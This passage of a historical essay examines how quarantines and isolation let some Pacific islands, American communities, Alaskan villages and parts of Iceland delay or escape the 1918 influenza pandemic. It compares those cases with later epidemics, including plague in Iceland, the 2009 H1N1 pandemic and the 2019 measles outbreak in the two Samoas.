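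Nauru, a small phosphate-mining island, complicates the pattern. McLeod and colleagues list it among the islands that had no border control and caught influenza at about the same time as Fiji and Tahiti. Underwood (1989), in *Population History of Nauru*, also dates the epidemic to 1918–19, when it reportedly killed 230 Nauruans (18%). But the population counts she reproduces are 1,273 for 1918, 1,279 for 1919 and 1,086 for 1920, so the deaths must have come after the 1919 count. A brief report in the Lyttelton Times (1920), a New Zealand newspaper, confirms this, describing a serious outbreak of "pneumonic influenza" on Nauru that had killed seventy islanders by 14 September 1920.

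Influenza had also reached Nauru in 1918 but did not cause an epidemic. The catalogue of the British High Commission for the Western Pacific lists a file called *From Administrator, Nauru. Reports two cases of influenza at Nauru* (1918), which also reports two steamers in quarantine. According to the entry for a later file on the planned release of two ships, *From Administrator, Nauru. Reports circumstances in which the ships Pukaki and Tabo* (1918), one of the patients had died, the other was recovering and there were no new cases. Nauru therefore had some border control, and it escaped the main epidemic for nearly two years. If Nauru counts as a fifth place with a late epidemic, but one without strict quarantine, the chance that all four places with strict quarantine would be among the five latest rises to one in 66.

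The effect of quarantine is also hard to separate from that of remoteness. McLeod and colleagues doubt that distance or a shortage of ships protected the four places with strict quarantine, since influenza reached almost every other island in the Pacific. But a port with few ships can quarantine them more easily, so remoteness and quarantine may work together. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (2006), a review of the evidence behind World Health Organization advice, notes for example that Madagascar, in the Indian Ocean, imposed a rigorous quarantine and reported no influenza until April 1919, months later than the nearby African coast. The island's only contact with South Africa, where influenza was epidemic, was a single coastal steamboat.

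### Partial quarantine in Fiji and Tahiti

Fiji and Tahiti, the two places with partial quarantine, both had terrible epidemics. The exact death toll on Tahiti is uncertain. McLeod and colleagues give a rate of 190 deaths per 1,000 people, while Gara, in a study of the pandemic among Aboriginal people in South Australia, gives over 150.

Fiji is weaker evidence against partial quarantine than it first appears, because influenza may already have been there. The British Ministry of Health summarised a report by the colony's chief medical officer, who thought it might be impossible to say how the epidemic got in. Influenza had been present in widely separated districts for some months, and some cases were severe. Suva had more cases in October. The main epidemic then broke out in mid-November, and the officer thought 85 to 90% of people in and around Suva caught it.

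He may have had his own reasons for calling the origin a mystery. McLane writes that Fiji's medical staff had warning of the pandemic but discounted the risk, and were under strong economic pressure to avoid quarantine. The dates also suggest that the *Talune* brought the infection. The ship docked at Suva on 4 November, and the first deaths there came on 17 November. In 1918 most victims died of bacterial pneumonia more than a week after falling ill, so a gap of 13 days is about right.

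If the *Talune* did bring the epidemic, either the passengers who landed or the Fijian labourers who unloaded her cargo during quarantine could have carried it ashore. At Accra, on the West African coast, officials knew in advance that a ship had influenza aboard and quarantined her, but the disease still spread to dock workers and then into the country. Holding every passenger would not have prevented the disease from spreading through dock workers.

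### Australia's quarantine and the islands it supplied

Australia had the largest of these quarantines and kept the best records. From October 1918 it held any ship that had influenza aboard during the voyage, counting the waiting time from the most recent case. Staff took the temperature of everyone in quarantine at least once a day and moved anyone above 99°F (37.2°C) to hospital for observation.

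According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, 79 infected ships carrying 2,795 patients had arrived in Australia by May 1919, and another 149 ships had gone through quarantine without a case. Nobody found direct evidence that infection had spread from any of these ships to the shore. In Sydney, 49 of the 326 people admitted to the quarantine hospital died, and two nurses caught influenza from patients. Health officials tracked the people they released from quarantine and did not suspect any of them of spreading it.

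Influenza still reached Australia, and nobody established how. J. H. L. Cumpston, the director of quarantine, believed it had arrived before the quarantine began, though he had no documents to prove it. Other reports describe ships' officers and returning soldiers who hid their illness to avoid a long wait in quarantine. Melbourne had cases in January 1919, and the authorities there were slow to disclose them. Soldiers then took influenza to New South Wales by train.

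Police checkpoints and interruptions to road and rail traffic did not noticeably slow the spread of influenza between Australia's mainland states. The island state of Tasmania began a strict quarantine on 27 January and kept influenza out until August. Comparing Tasmania with the mainland states gives better evidence that a sea barrier helped than comparing it with Tonga would, because the mainland states had similar populations, knew about the same danger and also tried to close their borders.

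The quarantine stations did less to protect the people on the ships. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* (Alahakoon, Taylor and McCaw, 2023) models the outbreaks on four of the 79 infected ships, the only four with sufficiently detailed records. On the *Medic*, 313 of 989 people caught influenza. The model indicates that about 18 more would have caught it if everyone had stayed on board at Sydney, though the plausible range is wide. On the *Boonah*, 470 of 1,080 people caught it, and taking people off the ship made almost no difference. These calculations cover only infections on board, so they do not measure how well the stations protected Australia.

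The outbreak on the *Boonah* provides a check on the theory of long voyages. Alahakoon and colleagues estimate that one case aboard would infect about 2.5 people if everyone was susceptible. That is half the number Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith's formula gives, but it was enough to sustain influenza for the whole 17-day passage from South Africa.

Australia also quarantined ships that were leaving for the islands. Cumpston compared the results in a passage the Ministry of Health published in 1920. Tonga and Samoa, which got their supplies from New Zealand, had very high death rates. New Caledonia, the Solomon Islands, the New Hebrides, Norfolk Island, New Guinea and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands dealt only with Australia, and all escaped the pandemic.

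Cumpston was judging his own work, and his comparison is flawed because Australia had no known epidemic on shore until January 1919. Until then, a ship from Sydney was much less dangerous than one from Auckland, even without quarantine. Australia's quarantine of arriving ships may have protected these islands more than its quarantine of departing ships did.

The evidence from New Caledonia is better. Shanks and Brundage note that the only people there who reportedly had influenza during the quarantine were already in isolation at the port, so some infection arrived and officials contained it. Influenza finally got through in July 1921 on ships from Sydney and Wallis Island.

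### When influenza finally came

Shanks and Brundage described what later happened on six islands or island groups that missed the main pandemic. The table shows five of them. The sixth is Yule Island, off Papua, where the death rate rose as high as 6.8% in epidemic years. The effect of influenza is harder to pick out there because the death rate was about 3% even in ordinary years.

| Place | Epidemic | How many fell ill | Share of the population who died |
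|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | 1926 | At least 25% | About 0.1% |
| New Caledonia | 1921 | 80% of local people, 42% of Europeans | About 0.1% |
| Rotuma | 1927–28 | Not given | 3.8% |
| Niue | 1944 | 2,351 people | About 4% |
| Jaluit | 1931 | Not given | 8.6% |

Many people fell ill even on the islands with few deaths. New Caledonia's epidemic reached most of the population and killed 34 people out of about 33,000, roughly one death for every 400 to 800 people who fell ill. On Niue, one in 18 died. The islands differed in how dangerous the illness was, which quarantine cannot directly explain.

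Sources disagree about when influenza returned to American Samoa. McLeod and colleagues give 1920 and report no deaths, while Shanks and Brundage give 1926. McLane mentions both dates, writing that some people believe a mild form arrived late in 1920 but that the question will stay open because nobody could identify strains then. The 1926 epidemic is not in doubt, but if influenza also arrived in 1920, American Samoa kept it out for about two years rather than eight, and some people may have had a little immunity by 1926.

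These figures are rough. Shanks and Brundage warn that some of the islands may not have missed the pandemic, and their list for Niue includes a 1921 epidemic marked with a question mark. They also chose islands with a recorded later epidemic. An island that missed the pandemic and then had a mild, unrecorded outbreak would not appear, so severe epidemics may be over-represented among the most remote places.

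### Why some late epidemics were mild

The virus may have weakened as it spread. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection that arrived in August 1919 was milder than the one on the mainland, and death rates among people of mostly European descent fit this idea. About 5 per 1,000 European New Zealanders died in late 1918, compared with 2.4 per 1,000 people in mainland Australia after January 1919 and 0.81 per 1,000 in Tasmania after August.

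Influenza was mild for most Australians but devastating for Indigenous Australians. *Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century* (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that they died at 172 times the rate of Europeans. *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region*, a review of the region's health, reports that half the people died in some Aboriginal communities. These deaths came after Australia's quarantine had delayed the virus by about three months. Nauru's epidemic came later still, in September 1920, and killed 18% of Nauruans. If the virus was weakening, that did not save people who were vulnerable for other reasons.

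The late epidemics may have come from different viruses. Shanks and Brundage favour this explanation for American Samoa, where the death rate in 1926 was about 200 times lower than in Western Samoa in 1918. They point to genetic studies that suggest three lineages of H1N1, the type of influenza that caused the 1918 pandemic, were already circulating before it. A different virus is quite likely after eight years, but the argument is partly circular, because the low death rate is the main evidence that the virus was different.

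The epidemics closer to 1918 are more contentious. In a 2018 review in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, *The unusually diverse mortality patterns in the Pacific region*, Shanks, Wilson and colleagues treat the pandemic in the Pacific as lasting from November 1918 until the New Caledonia outbreak of July 1921. They think a single strain probably caused all of it. They attribute the range of death rates, from under 0.1% in Tasmania to 22% in Western Samoa, to past influenza epidemics, isolation, ethnicity, sex and the chance of encountering dangerous bacteria while ill.

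Tarantola, Horwood and colleagues (2018) replied in *Host and viral genetic diversity can contribute to explain 1918 influenza mortality* that the assumption of a single strain "might be unfounded", since influenza reached different territories at different times. The objection is fair because nobody at the time could compare the viruses. But death rates can differ greatly without different strains. The same infection reached Fiji, Western Samoa and Tonga on the *Talune* within a few days, and killed about 5% of people in Fiji, about 20% in Western Samoa and 4 to 8% in Tonga.

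Differences between groups on one island are even harder to attribute to the virus. On Saipan, in the northern Pacific, 12% of Chamorros and 0.4% of Caroline Islanders died, according to Shanks and Brundage. Death rates in Fiji were 5.7% for indigenous Fijians and 1.4% for Europeans, and in New Zealand they were 4.2% for Māori and 0.5% for Europeans. The groups on each island probably met the same strain in the same season, so the differences must have come from the people or their living conditions.

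Shanks and Brundage think the main explanation was prior exposure, including to the bacteria that caused most of the fatal pneumonia. They find the same pattern in armies. Australian Army nurses and medical officers caught influenza about as often as others in the army, despite constant contact with patients, but died less often than any other occupational group. In the US Army, 60% of the soldiers who died of influenza and pneumonia had served for less than four months. Soldiers newly gathered on American troopships were much more likely to die once ill than the ships' permanent crews. Nurses, experienced soldiers and sailors had all spent longer among crowds of strangers and their germs.

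This explanation fits New Caledonia, a busy colony that traded with Australia, and the deadly epidemics on Niue and Jaluit, but it doesn't fit the two Samoas. Samoans travelled freely between the two territories, so they must have had similar histories of infection in 1918. American Samoa then spent years behind a quarantine and, if anything, had less exposure. If prior exposure alone determined severity, its 1926 epidemic should have been as bad as Western Samoa's in 1918. A milder virus is the more likely reason that it was not.

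Better care probably helped too. McLane writes that officials in American Samoa restricted travel between villages for three weeks in August and September 1926, closed the schools, and banned church meetings and choir practice. Medical officers toured constantly with food and drugs. In Western Samoa in 1918, whole households lay ill with nobody to bring them water. Slower spread also makes care easier, since fewer people are ill at once. Still, care alone is unlikely to account for a 200-fold difference. According to McLane, Tonga's government collapsed and left people to look after themselves, yet its death rate was less than half of Western Samoa's.

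In comparisons between ethnic groups, it is difficult to separate the effects of care from those of earlier exposure to infections. Europeans in the colonies had usually been exposed to more infections, but they were also richer, less crowded and better fed. Shanks and Brundage acknowledge that poverty, crowding and malnutrition may have contributed. Saipan is interesting because neither group was European, but the death rates alone cannot show whether the Caroline Islanders had been exposed to more infections, lived differently or inherited some resistance.

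Tarantola and colleagues suggest in their title that human genes played a part. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) argues that genes are not needed to explain why first epidemics killed so many islanders and later ones killed far fewer. The paper simulates three new infections reaching an island of 1,000 people and returning 15 years later. Without any genetic change, the model could produce a first disaster that killed at least a fifth of the population in three months, followed by much smaller losses. It did so under a wider range of conditions if an infection was assumed to become less deadly as more people became immune to it. This assumption is plausible because children who grow up among infections often catch them at an age when they are less dangerous, and because fewer people fall ill at the same time when many are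 immune. Isolation could therefore have caused the pattern, but the model cannot rule out a contribution from genes.

No single explanation fits every island. A different or weaker virus best explains the mild epidemic in American Samoa, while prior exposure and living conditions best explain why influenza was much deadlier for some peoples than for others who caught it at the same time. Either explanation could be right for New Caledonia.

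### The cost of isolation

People on islands that infections rarely reach have fewer epidemics but also fewer chances to build up immunity. Penman and colleagues note that deadly influenza struck Niue, New Guinea and the Marshall Islands decades after 1918, even though the viruses responsible were not especially lethal in other countries. This also happened in the Aleutian Islands, near Alaska, so it was not limited to Polynesians or Micronesians.

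Measles reached Rotuma for the first time in 1911 and killed about 16% of the population. According to Shanks and Brundage, this convinced the colonial administrators that isolated people were exceptionally vulnerable, and they stopped all shipping to the island from November 1918 to February 1919. The pandemic apparently never arrived. Influenza reached the island in 1927 and caused fewer deaths than measles had, but far more than influenza had caused in American Samoa a year earlier.

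One earlier epidemic did not give Jaluit lasting protection. Influenza killed about 100 people there in 1910, roughly a tenth of the population, and another 140 in 1931. This and Niue's later history fit Shanks and Brundage's view that people need contact with many infections to be protected. After the wartime airfield opened Niue to regular contact, influenza returned in 1949 and 1957, and then five times between 1976 and 1983. More than 30% of people fell ill in each of those last five epidemics, but very few died. Exposure may be only part of the reason, because by then Niue also had access to antibiotics, which can treat the bacterial pneumonia that caused most deaths in 1918.

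Whether isolation saves lives in the long run depends on how much it reduces the number of epidemics and how much deadlier it makes each one. At the death rates of the 1944 epidemic on Niue and the 1921 epidemic in New Caledonia, Niue could have at most one epidemic for every forty in New Caledonia without losing a larger share of its people. The two epidemics probably involved different viruses, so the ratio only illustrates how effective a barrier must be if it also keeps people from acquiring immunity.

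The 1918 virus was far more dangerous than most influenza, so there was more to gain from avoiding it. American Samoa and New Caledonia had regular outside contact before the pandemic, closed themselves off to keep it out, and later resumed normal traffic. They avoided the worst epidemic of the century and lost about one person in a thousand when influenza returned. Niue and Jaluit had been isolated for much longer, and not by choice. They also missed the pandemic but remained vulnerable to the ordinary influenza that came after it.

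## Towns, institutions and villages that tried to shut influenza out

Communities on land could also close themselves to influenza, but they had to block roads, trails and railways as well as ports. In *A Historical Assessment of Nonpharmaceutical Disease Containment Strategies* (2006), a long report for a US defence agency, Markel, Stern and colleagues looked for places in the United States that had done this. Their paper on protective sequestration summarises the report.

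### Seven American communities

The researchers started from Edwin Jordan's 1927 survey of the pandemic, then checked and extended its list using more than 350 government reports, over 1,400 newspaper and journal articles, and archives in 34 places. To qualify, a community had to have few cases compared with its surroundings and no more than one death from influenza or pneumonia while its measures were in force between September and December 1918.

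Several places known for escaping influenza failed this check, leaving seven communities. Alfred Crosby wrote in his history that Darien and Milford in Connecticut had no deaths, but state health reports and local newspapers contradict this. Camp Custer, an army base on Jordan's list, had 672 deaths from pneumonia in two months.

| Community | Population | Period of closure | While measures lasted | Afterwards |
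|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yerba Buena naval station, California | About 6,000 | 23 September to 21 November | No cases | 28 cases and 5 deaths by the end of January |
| Gunnison, Colorado | 1,329 in town, 5,590 in the county | 31 October to 20 January or 5 February | No cases in town; 2 cases and 1 death in the county | At least 140 cases and 5 deaths in March 1919 |
| Western Pennsylvania Institution for the Blind, Pittsburgh | 179 students | Early October to late November | No cases | 12 cases, no deaths |
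| Trudeau tuberculosis sanatorium, New York | About 150 patients | Already secluded | No cases | 27 cases and 1 death in February 1919 |
| Princeton University, New Jersey | 1,142 students | Limits on travel, 8 October to 21 December | 68 cases, no student deaths | No separate count |
| Bryn Mawr College, Pennsylvania | 465 students | About 1 October to 7 November | 110 cases, no deaths | Unknown |
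| Fletcher, Vermont | 737 | None | 2 cases, no deaths | At least 2 cases in January 1919 |

Some of these places hardly escaped. Nearly a quarter of Bryn Mawr's students caught influenza, and one of them kept visiting a department store in Philadelphia during the closure. Princeton's count of 68 cases covers only its army trainees. Nobody has figures for the navy trainees, about 30% of the students, so the real number was probably higher.

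Fletcher took risks and was lucky. In mid-September its residents went to a county fair and a Red Cross dance. A soldier then came home for a wedding with 120 guests. He came from Camp Devens, a Massachusetts base where more than 14,000 men fell ill that month. Fletcher still avoided an outbreak, so precautions may have done less to protect other communities than their officials believed.

Markel and colleagues therefore called all seven escapes "provisional". They could not tell whether to credit officials' decisions, the virus's unexplained tendency to miss some places, or geography, sparse population and luck. They thought the case that closure had worked was strongest at Yerba Buena and possibly Gunnison.

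### Yerba Buena and Mare Island

Yerba Buena, a small island in San Francisco Bay, had no bridge in 1918. The Navy's medical bureau had warned its stations about influenza in August but advised against quarantine, calling it "impracticable". The commandant of the island's naval station imposed one anyway on 23 September, the day before newspapers reported San Francisco's first case. Everyone had to stay on the island, and no visitors could land. Tugs still brought supplies, but their crews had to keep 20 feet away from the sailors on the dock.

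The Navy also kept sending some recruits. Before the recruits boarded the ferry, staff sprayed their noses and throats with antiseptic and gave them masks. The recruits then spent several days in a quarantine camp, where they had to stay 20 feet apart. Later histories describe armed guards with orders to shoot anyone who landed, but Markel and colleagues found no record of them.

The island reopened on 21 November, when the epidemic seemed to be over, and had its first case on 6 December. Five people died of influenza or pneumonia after that, about 0.08% of the station's population. San Francisco lost about 3,700 of its 500,000 people, or 0.7%, in the autumn and winter. Age cannot explain the island's lower death rate, because most of its people were young sailors and the pandemic was unusually deadly for young adults. However, no figures for the station survive from February to April 1919.

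Mare Island, a navy yard about 35 miles away, had the same warnings but decided against a general quarantine. Its medical officers thought one would be "impracticable and valueless", and planned to bring in extra doctors and nurses instead. The yard stopped leave for enlisted men on 27 September, but officers and shipyard workers continued to come and go. Its epidemic began on 5 October. Two days later officials asked the Navy to send no more recruits, but the Navy mostly ignored the request. The yard's marines had been almost free of influenza until new recruits arrived by train.

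Yerba Buena had an easier task than Mare Island, which was a working shipyard in wartime and whose civilian workers lived in the neighbouring town. Mare Island could not have closed as tightly without stopping much of its work.

### Gunnison

Gunnison was on two railway lines. On 8 October the county closed its schools, although the town had only a few doubtful cases. Sargents, thirty miles away, had 30 to 40 cases. The local newspaper's editor thought nothing could keep influenza out, and hoped only that people would not all fall ill at once.

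The county physician closed the whole county on 31 October. Barricades and signs on the main roads directed drivers to go through without stopping or enter quarantine. Returning residents and train passengers who got off in the county had to spend two days in quarantine.

The order failed within three hours. Officials had just detained a state senator and several other passengers when they learned that the physician had no authority in the county's incorporated towns, including Gunnison. They had to release the travellers, who agreed to isolate at home. The next day local officials gave another doctor, J. W. Rockefeller, authority over the entire county. The authorities also jailed two motorists from Nebraska who tried to get around a barricade.

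Influenza had already entered the county. Ellen Gavette met her sick sister at the railway station, caught the infection and died on 4 November. The sisters had gone to rest at their ranch, which probably kept them from infecting many others.

A two-day quarantine was also risky, because influenza can take longer than that to cause symptoms. In late November the county extended it to five days. In December it banned the sale of train tickets to anywhere in the county except Gunnison town, so that officials could meet every arrival.

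The nearby town of Montrose reopened its schools on 2 December and had 26 new cases within days, so Gunnison postponed its own reopening. By late December people were restless. Officials agreed to open the elementary schools on 6 January, but Rockefeller resigned in protest and the town's health officer then blocked the plan. The schools opened on 20 January, and the quarantine ended across the county on 5 February.

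These dates explain an inconsistency in the shorter paper by Markel and colleagues. Its text gives Gunnison's period of protection as four months, but its table dates the full closure from 31 October to 20 January, less than twelve weeks. Four months is the time from the first school closures to the end of the quarantine on 5 February. The strict quarantine lasted 97 days, or just over three months.

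The town may also have had a few cases, despite its record of none. As late as January, the newspaper mentioned several mild suspected cases in and around town that nobody could test. Gunnison had delayed influenza until March 1919, when the next wave caused at least 140 cases in the county. Few people died in that wave. The dead included at least five young people, about 0.09% of the population.

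### Choosing cases by their outcome

Markel and colleagues conclude that protective sequestration offered the best chance of avoiding influenza. Their method gives this little support, because they looked for communities that had escaped. If closure made no difference and one town in fifty escaped by chance, a search for towns that escaped would still find some that had closed, and would miss all the towns that had closed and caught influenza anyway.

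Their definition of an escape is also generous because it ignores deaths after the measures ended. Yerba Buena counts as an escape even though five people died within about two months of its reopening.

Still, the timing of the later cases is evidence that closure helped, since influenza would be unlikely to miss these places by chance and then arrive so soon after they opened. Influenza appeared at Yerba Buena 15 days after it reopened. The Institution for the Blind had no cases during its closure, although about 4,500 people died in the surrounding city of Pittsburgh. It then let its students go home for Thanksgiving, and 12 had influenza when they returned.

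The researchers later compared 43 American cities. The University of Michigan's *1918 Influenza Escape Communities* reports that cities that used several measures early and kept them up had lower peak and total death rates. This comparison is better evidence about slowing an epidemic, but it cannot show how often a closed community keeps influenza out, because no sizeable American city escaped.

### Alaska's towns

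A study of Alaska by Khakurel and colleagues includes some of the failures missing from studies of places that escaped influenza. It covers 14 of the territory's 42 local units, along with four Native villages. The researchers chose places with surviving information about the epidemic and the measures taken against it, whether or not those places had escaped. They took closure dates from 15 newspapers and other records, and counted 1,024 death certificates for influenza and pneumonia from October 1918 to January 1919.

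Eight of the 14 units had no recorded deaths from the epidemic, and six had outbreaks. All eight had tried to keep influenza out, and so had at least four of the six. Of those four, Nome held a ship's passengers, Juneau and Cordova were under the governor's port quarantine, and Douglas closed itself for 41 days. So at least 12 places tried, and eight succeeded. Khakurel and colleagues describe the eight as using preventive measures and the other six as trying to control spread, which makes prevention look completely successful.

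Some of the eight may have gained little protection from their recorded measures. Influenza reached Alaska in late October, but Copper Center has no recorded closure before 18 December, Kennecott none before 21 December, Akiak none before 8 January, and Marshall none before 24 January. Distance may have protected these four during the first weeks, and scarce snow made overland travel difficult that autumn. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *The Great Pandemic*, the governor posted marshals at ports, trailheads and river mouths, which may also have helped protect them.

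The table shows the six units with outbreaks. The percentages use populations from 1910, so they are approximate.

| Place | Population in 1910 | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nome | 3,924 | 334 | 8.5% |
| Kenai | 1,692 | 24 | 1.4% |
| Juneau | 2,910 | 27 | 0.9% |
| Ketchikan | 3,520 | 21 | 0.6% |
| Douglas | 1,722 | 6 | 0.3% |
| Cordova | 1,779 | 6 | 0.3% |

Khakurel and colleagues compare these rates with an average of 3.7% for Alaska and suggest that local measures saved lives. That average leaves out areas with no deaths, which makes the measures look more effective. They acknowledge that people in the south-east, where Juneau, Douglas and Ketchikan lie, may also have had better medical care.

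Their estimates of how fast influenza spread are less convincing. They calculate that each case led, on average, to 0.31 new cases in places with measures, excluding Nome, and 0.92 across Alaska. An epidemic can grow only if this number is above one. Alaska had more than a thousand deaths, so the 0.92 figure suggests that the method, which used deaths from the first 20 days, missed much of the spread.

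Nome's outbreak is usually blamed on releasing the steamship *Victoria*'s passengers after three days, but Senior Voice Alaska's *1918* (2015) gives the quarantine as five days in hospital. The crew could also have infected anyone they met while the ship's mail was being unloaded. The mail had been fumigated, and according to Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Historical Spotlight* (2018), it left for other communities 12 hours after the ship arrived. If the quarantine did last five days, contact with the crew is a more likely explanation than early release.

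Douglas had no deaths during its first closure, while Juneau, just across the water, had 19. A newspaper report from 13 November mentions a ferry still running, so the closure was not complete. Six people died after Douglas reopened in December, and the town closed again for 16 days.

At least two of the eight escapes were temporary. Fairbanks and Nenana had guarded their trails and made healthy residents wear armbands or badges, but influenza reached both towns in the spring of 1920. The National Park Service's *The Flu Pandemic hit Nenana 100 Years Ago* puts the death toll in Nenana at 60 to 65 people, nearly 10% of the population. A month earlier, the local health board had told residents not to worry.

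A minister in Nenana wrote that more than 200 people there were ill at once and that nurses were too few. He estimated that over 800 of Fairbanks's 1,200 people fell ill, but only twenty-odd died, or about 2%. He thought that Fairbanks had a milder form of influenza and was better equipped to care for the sick. Better care seems the likelier explanation, because the towns were close together and had their epidemics within weeks of each other.

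### Villages that posted guards

Alaska Natives made up 48% of the territory's population but 82% of its documented influenza deaths, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *In rural Alaska, COVID-19 evokes memories of a past pandemic*. Many of them died in villages near Nome. Senior Voice Alaska writes that influenza followed the mail carriers' routes to York and Wales, and that some carriers had the governor's quarantine order with them. About 200 people died at Wales. At Brevig Mission, 72 of the 80 Iñupiat residents died in five days, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1918–19*. Bering Straits Native Corporation estimates that the region lost 30 to 40% of its people by the end of January.

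Villages that had warning could close their trails. Shishmaref and Shaktoolik posted armed guards. Khakurel and colleagues report that voluntary quarantines protected White Mountain, Elim and Chignik. Influenza never reached Mountain Village either. Its schoolteacher wrote that people found it hard to stop gathering, but did so to keep their families safe. The accounts of White Mountain and Elim contradict Voice of America's claim that Shishmaref was the only village in the Bering Strait region to keep influenza out.

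Travellers from Teller brought influenza into the lower part of Mary's Igloo despite a quarantine. Teachers and village leaders then closed off the upper part. Many people died in the lower part, but the closure seems to have protected the upper part. A community could therefore save some of its people after its outer barrier failed, if it divided itself quickly.

Selection affects these stories too, because a village that posted guards and escaped had many people left to remember it. Brevig Mission had only eight survivors, so if anyone there tried to close the trails, the attempt could easily have gone unrecorded.

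### Iceland's closed roads

Influenza spread through the south and west of Iceland in late 1918. People blocked the roads to the north and east and quarantined ships, and an unbridged glacial river formed the rest of the barrier. According to *Comparative study of the influenza pandemic of 1918-1919 in two island nations*, this combination helped keep influenza out of the north and east, where about 36% of Icelanders lived. The paper also describes a New Zealand county that restricted travel and had a significantly lower death rate than the areas around it.

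*Lessons from the past* (2008) identifies 455 Icelanders who died of influenza within six weeks, more than 92% of the deaths in historical accounts. If people in the north and east had died at the same rate as those in the infected regions, about 250 to 280 more people would have died. The number would probably have been lower, because the infected regions included the capital and influenza spreads more easily in towns.

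Chance played some part, since a few communities on the infected side also escaped. But Iceland's barriers protected a large area with many separate settlements, which is harder to explain by luck than the escape of one village. Dowell and Bresee add that the north and east may also have avoided a second wave, in which case the barriers did more than delay infection.

### What escapes and failures had in common

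Early warning alone was not enough. Alaska's government knew of the danger in late September, about a month before influenza arrived. The territory still had 1,672 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 1918, nearly twice the rate for the whole United States, according to *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*. Mare Island had as much warning as Yerba Buena but did not use it to close itself off.

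A closure also needed someone with authority over everyone who might bring the infection in. Yerba Buena's commandant had that authority. Mare Island's officers could restrict their own men but could not stop the Navy from sending more. Native villages without a formal command could still close through their own leaders, much as American Samoa's chiefs organised patrols of the coast.

Even a strong authority needed people to cooperate. Bryn Mawr's president wanted strict punishment for anyone who broke the quarantine, but students still found ways out. Gunnison's residents accepted months of restrictions partly because they kept hearing about deaths in nearby towns. They lost patience in late December, when nobody in town had died and the closure seemed less urgent.

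None of these communities had to produce everything it used. The Institution for the Blind had installed a large cold store that summer, which probably helped it stay shut. Yerba Buena and Gunnison could take deliveries without letting the people who brought them mix with residents.

The hardest decision was when to reopen. Yerba Buena and the Institution for the Blind reopened as local epidemics faded, and both had cases within weeks. Gunnison stayed closed eleven weeks longer than Yerba Buena and still had cases in the next wave. Yerba Buena and Gunnison each lost about one person in a thousand after reopening. Nenana avoided influenza for much longer and then lost nearly one person in ten, so a longer delay did not guarantee a milder epidemic.

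## Isolated places in other epidemics, including COVID-19

Other epidemics reached isolated places by sailing ship or aeroplane instead of steamship, and in some of them people had a vaccine. These differences affected how long isolated places could stay uninfected and how much they gained from doing so.

### Plague in Iceland

Iceland missed the Black Death, the plague pandemic that reached England in 1348 and Norway in 1349. Icelanders depended on ships from Norway, and fewer seem to have sailed while plague was killing people in the Norwegian ports. Plague reached Iceland by sea in 1402 and lasted until 1404. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from about a third of the population to more than half.

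The dates are fairly certain, because Icelandic annals describe the epidemic of 1402 and nothing like it before. The death toll is much less certain, because Iceland had no full census until 1703 and historians have to rely on round numbers in the annals and later records of deserted farms. Historians also still argue about how the disease got from farm to farm, since medieval Iceland seems to have had no rats, whose fleas often spread plague.

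Plague reached Iceland half a century after it reached Norway in 1349. The delay spared most Icelanders alive in 1349, who died of other causes before plague arrived, but it did little for their grandchildren, who had no better treatment than the Norwegians had had.

### Influenza after air travel

In 1918 a Pacific island could keep influenza out by controlling its ships. By 2009, commercial flights served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn (Kool, Pavlin and colleagues, 2013, *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*). A new H1N1 influenza emerged in Mexico that April. French Polynesia confirmed the first case in the islands in June, after a tourist arrived from Boston. Nineteen countries and territories had confirmed cases by August. The 1918 pandemic had taken more than two and a half years to get from Western Samoa to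 New Caledonia.

Many islands checked the temperatures of arriving passengers. Kool and colleagues think this did little to delay the virus, because some passengers were still incubating it and others had taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever. The checks also took health workers away from their usual jobs. A few islands closed their ports and airports for up to two weeks but could not keep them closed. International health agencies advised against closing borders at all, which frustrated officials who knew what had happened in 1918.

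Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,200 people, may have been the only country to keep out the 2009 pandemic influenza virus by quarantine. Its only link was a ship from Apia every two weeks. From May 2009, travellers had to wait at least seven days in Apia, and nobody with symptoms could board. After a voyage of two to four days, passengers spent another seven days in isolation, some of them on an uninhabited islet. Nine people developed influenza-like illness, but the five samples sent to a laboratory were negative. In 2010 Tokelau vaccinated everyone aged two and over, so it could relax its quarantine.

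Tokelau's quarantine probably saved few lives, because the 2009 pandemic was mild. The highest death rate in the islands was 9.1 per 100,000, in the Cook Islands, where one person died. At that rate, Tokelau would have had about a one in ten chance of losing one person.

### Measles in the two Samoas

In 2019 the two Samoas had very different epidemics again, this time mainly because of vaccination. Samoa, as Western Samoa is now called, had stopped vaccinating children for eight months after two died from wrongly prepared vaccines. *The roles of emergency medical teams* (Casey, Mamea-Maa and colleagues, 2024) reports coverage of 40% for the first dose of measles vaccine and 28% for the second, while WHO/UNICEF's *Measles Outbreak in the Pacific* (2019) reports 31%. Measles arrived in late September, and by mid-January there had been 5,707 reported cases and 83 deaths, 73 of them among children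 under five.

Travellers from Apia soon took measles to American Samoa. By 9 December the territory had nine cases, four of them caught locally, according to the Associated Press's *American Samoa to begin mass measles vaccination this week* (2019). ReliefWeb's *No new confirmed cases for measles in American Samoa* (2020) gives 15 cases by early February. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports no deaths. American Samoa had about 0.3 cases per 1,000 people, compared with 29 per 1,000 in Samoa.

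Vaccination is the best explanation for this difference, but the evidence is not clear-cut. Precision Vaccinations' *American Samoa Continues Measles Vaccination Campaign* reports that 98% of American Samoa's children had received a first dose and 90% a second, but those figures date from 30 December, when the emergency campaign was already under way. Samoa News' *American Samoa continues prevention measures as measles cases rise in Samoa* reports that, before measles arrived, the territory's health department warned that many schoolchildren were behind on their vaccinations.

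American Samoa also closed its schools and restricted public gatherings. It kept its border open to travellers who could prove they had been vaccinated (The Coconet, *Update on the Samoa Measles Outbreak*, 2020). These measures probably helped, but measles was already spreading locally when they were introduced. Measles is so contagious that an outbreak of only 15 cases would be surprising unless most people were already immune.

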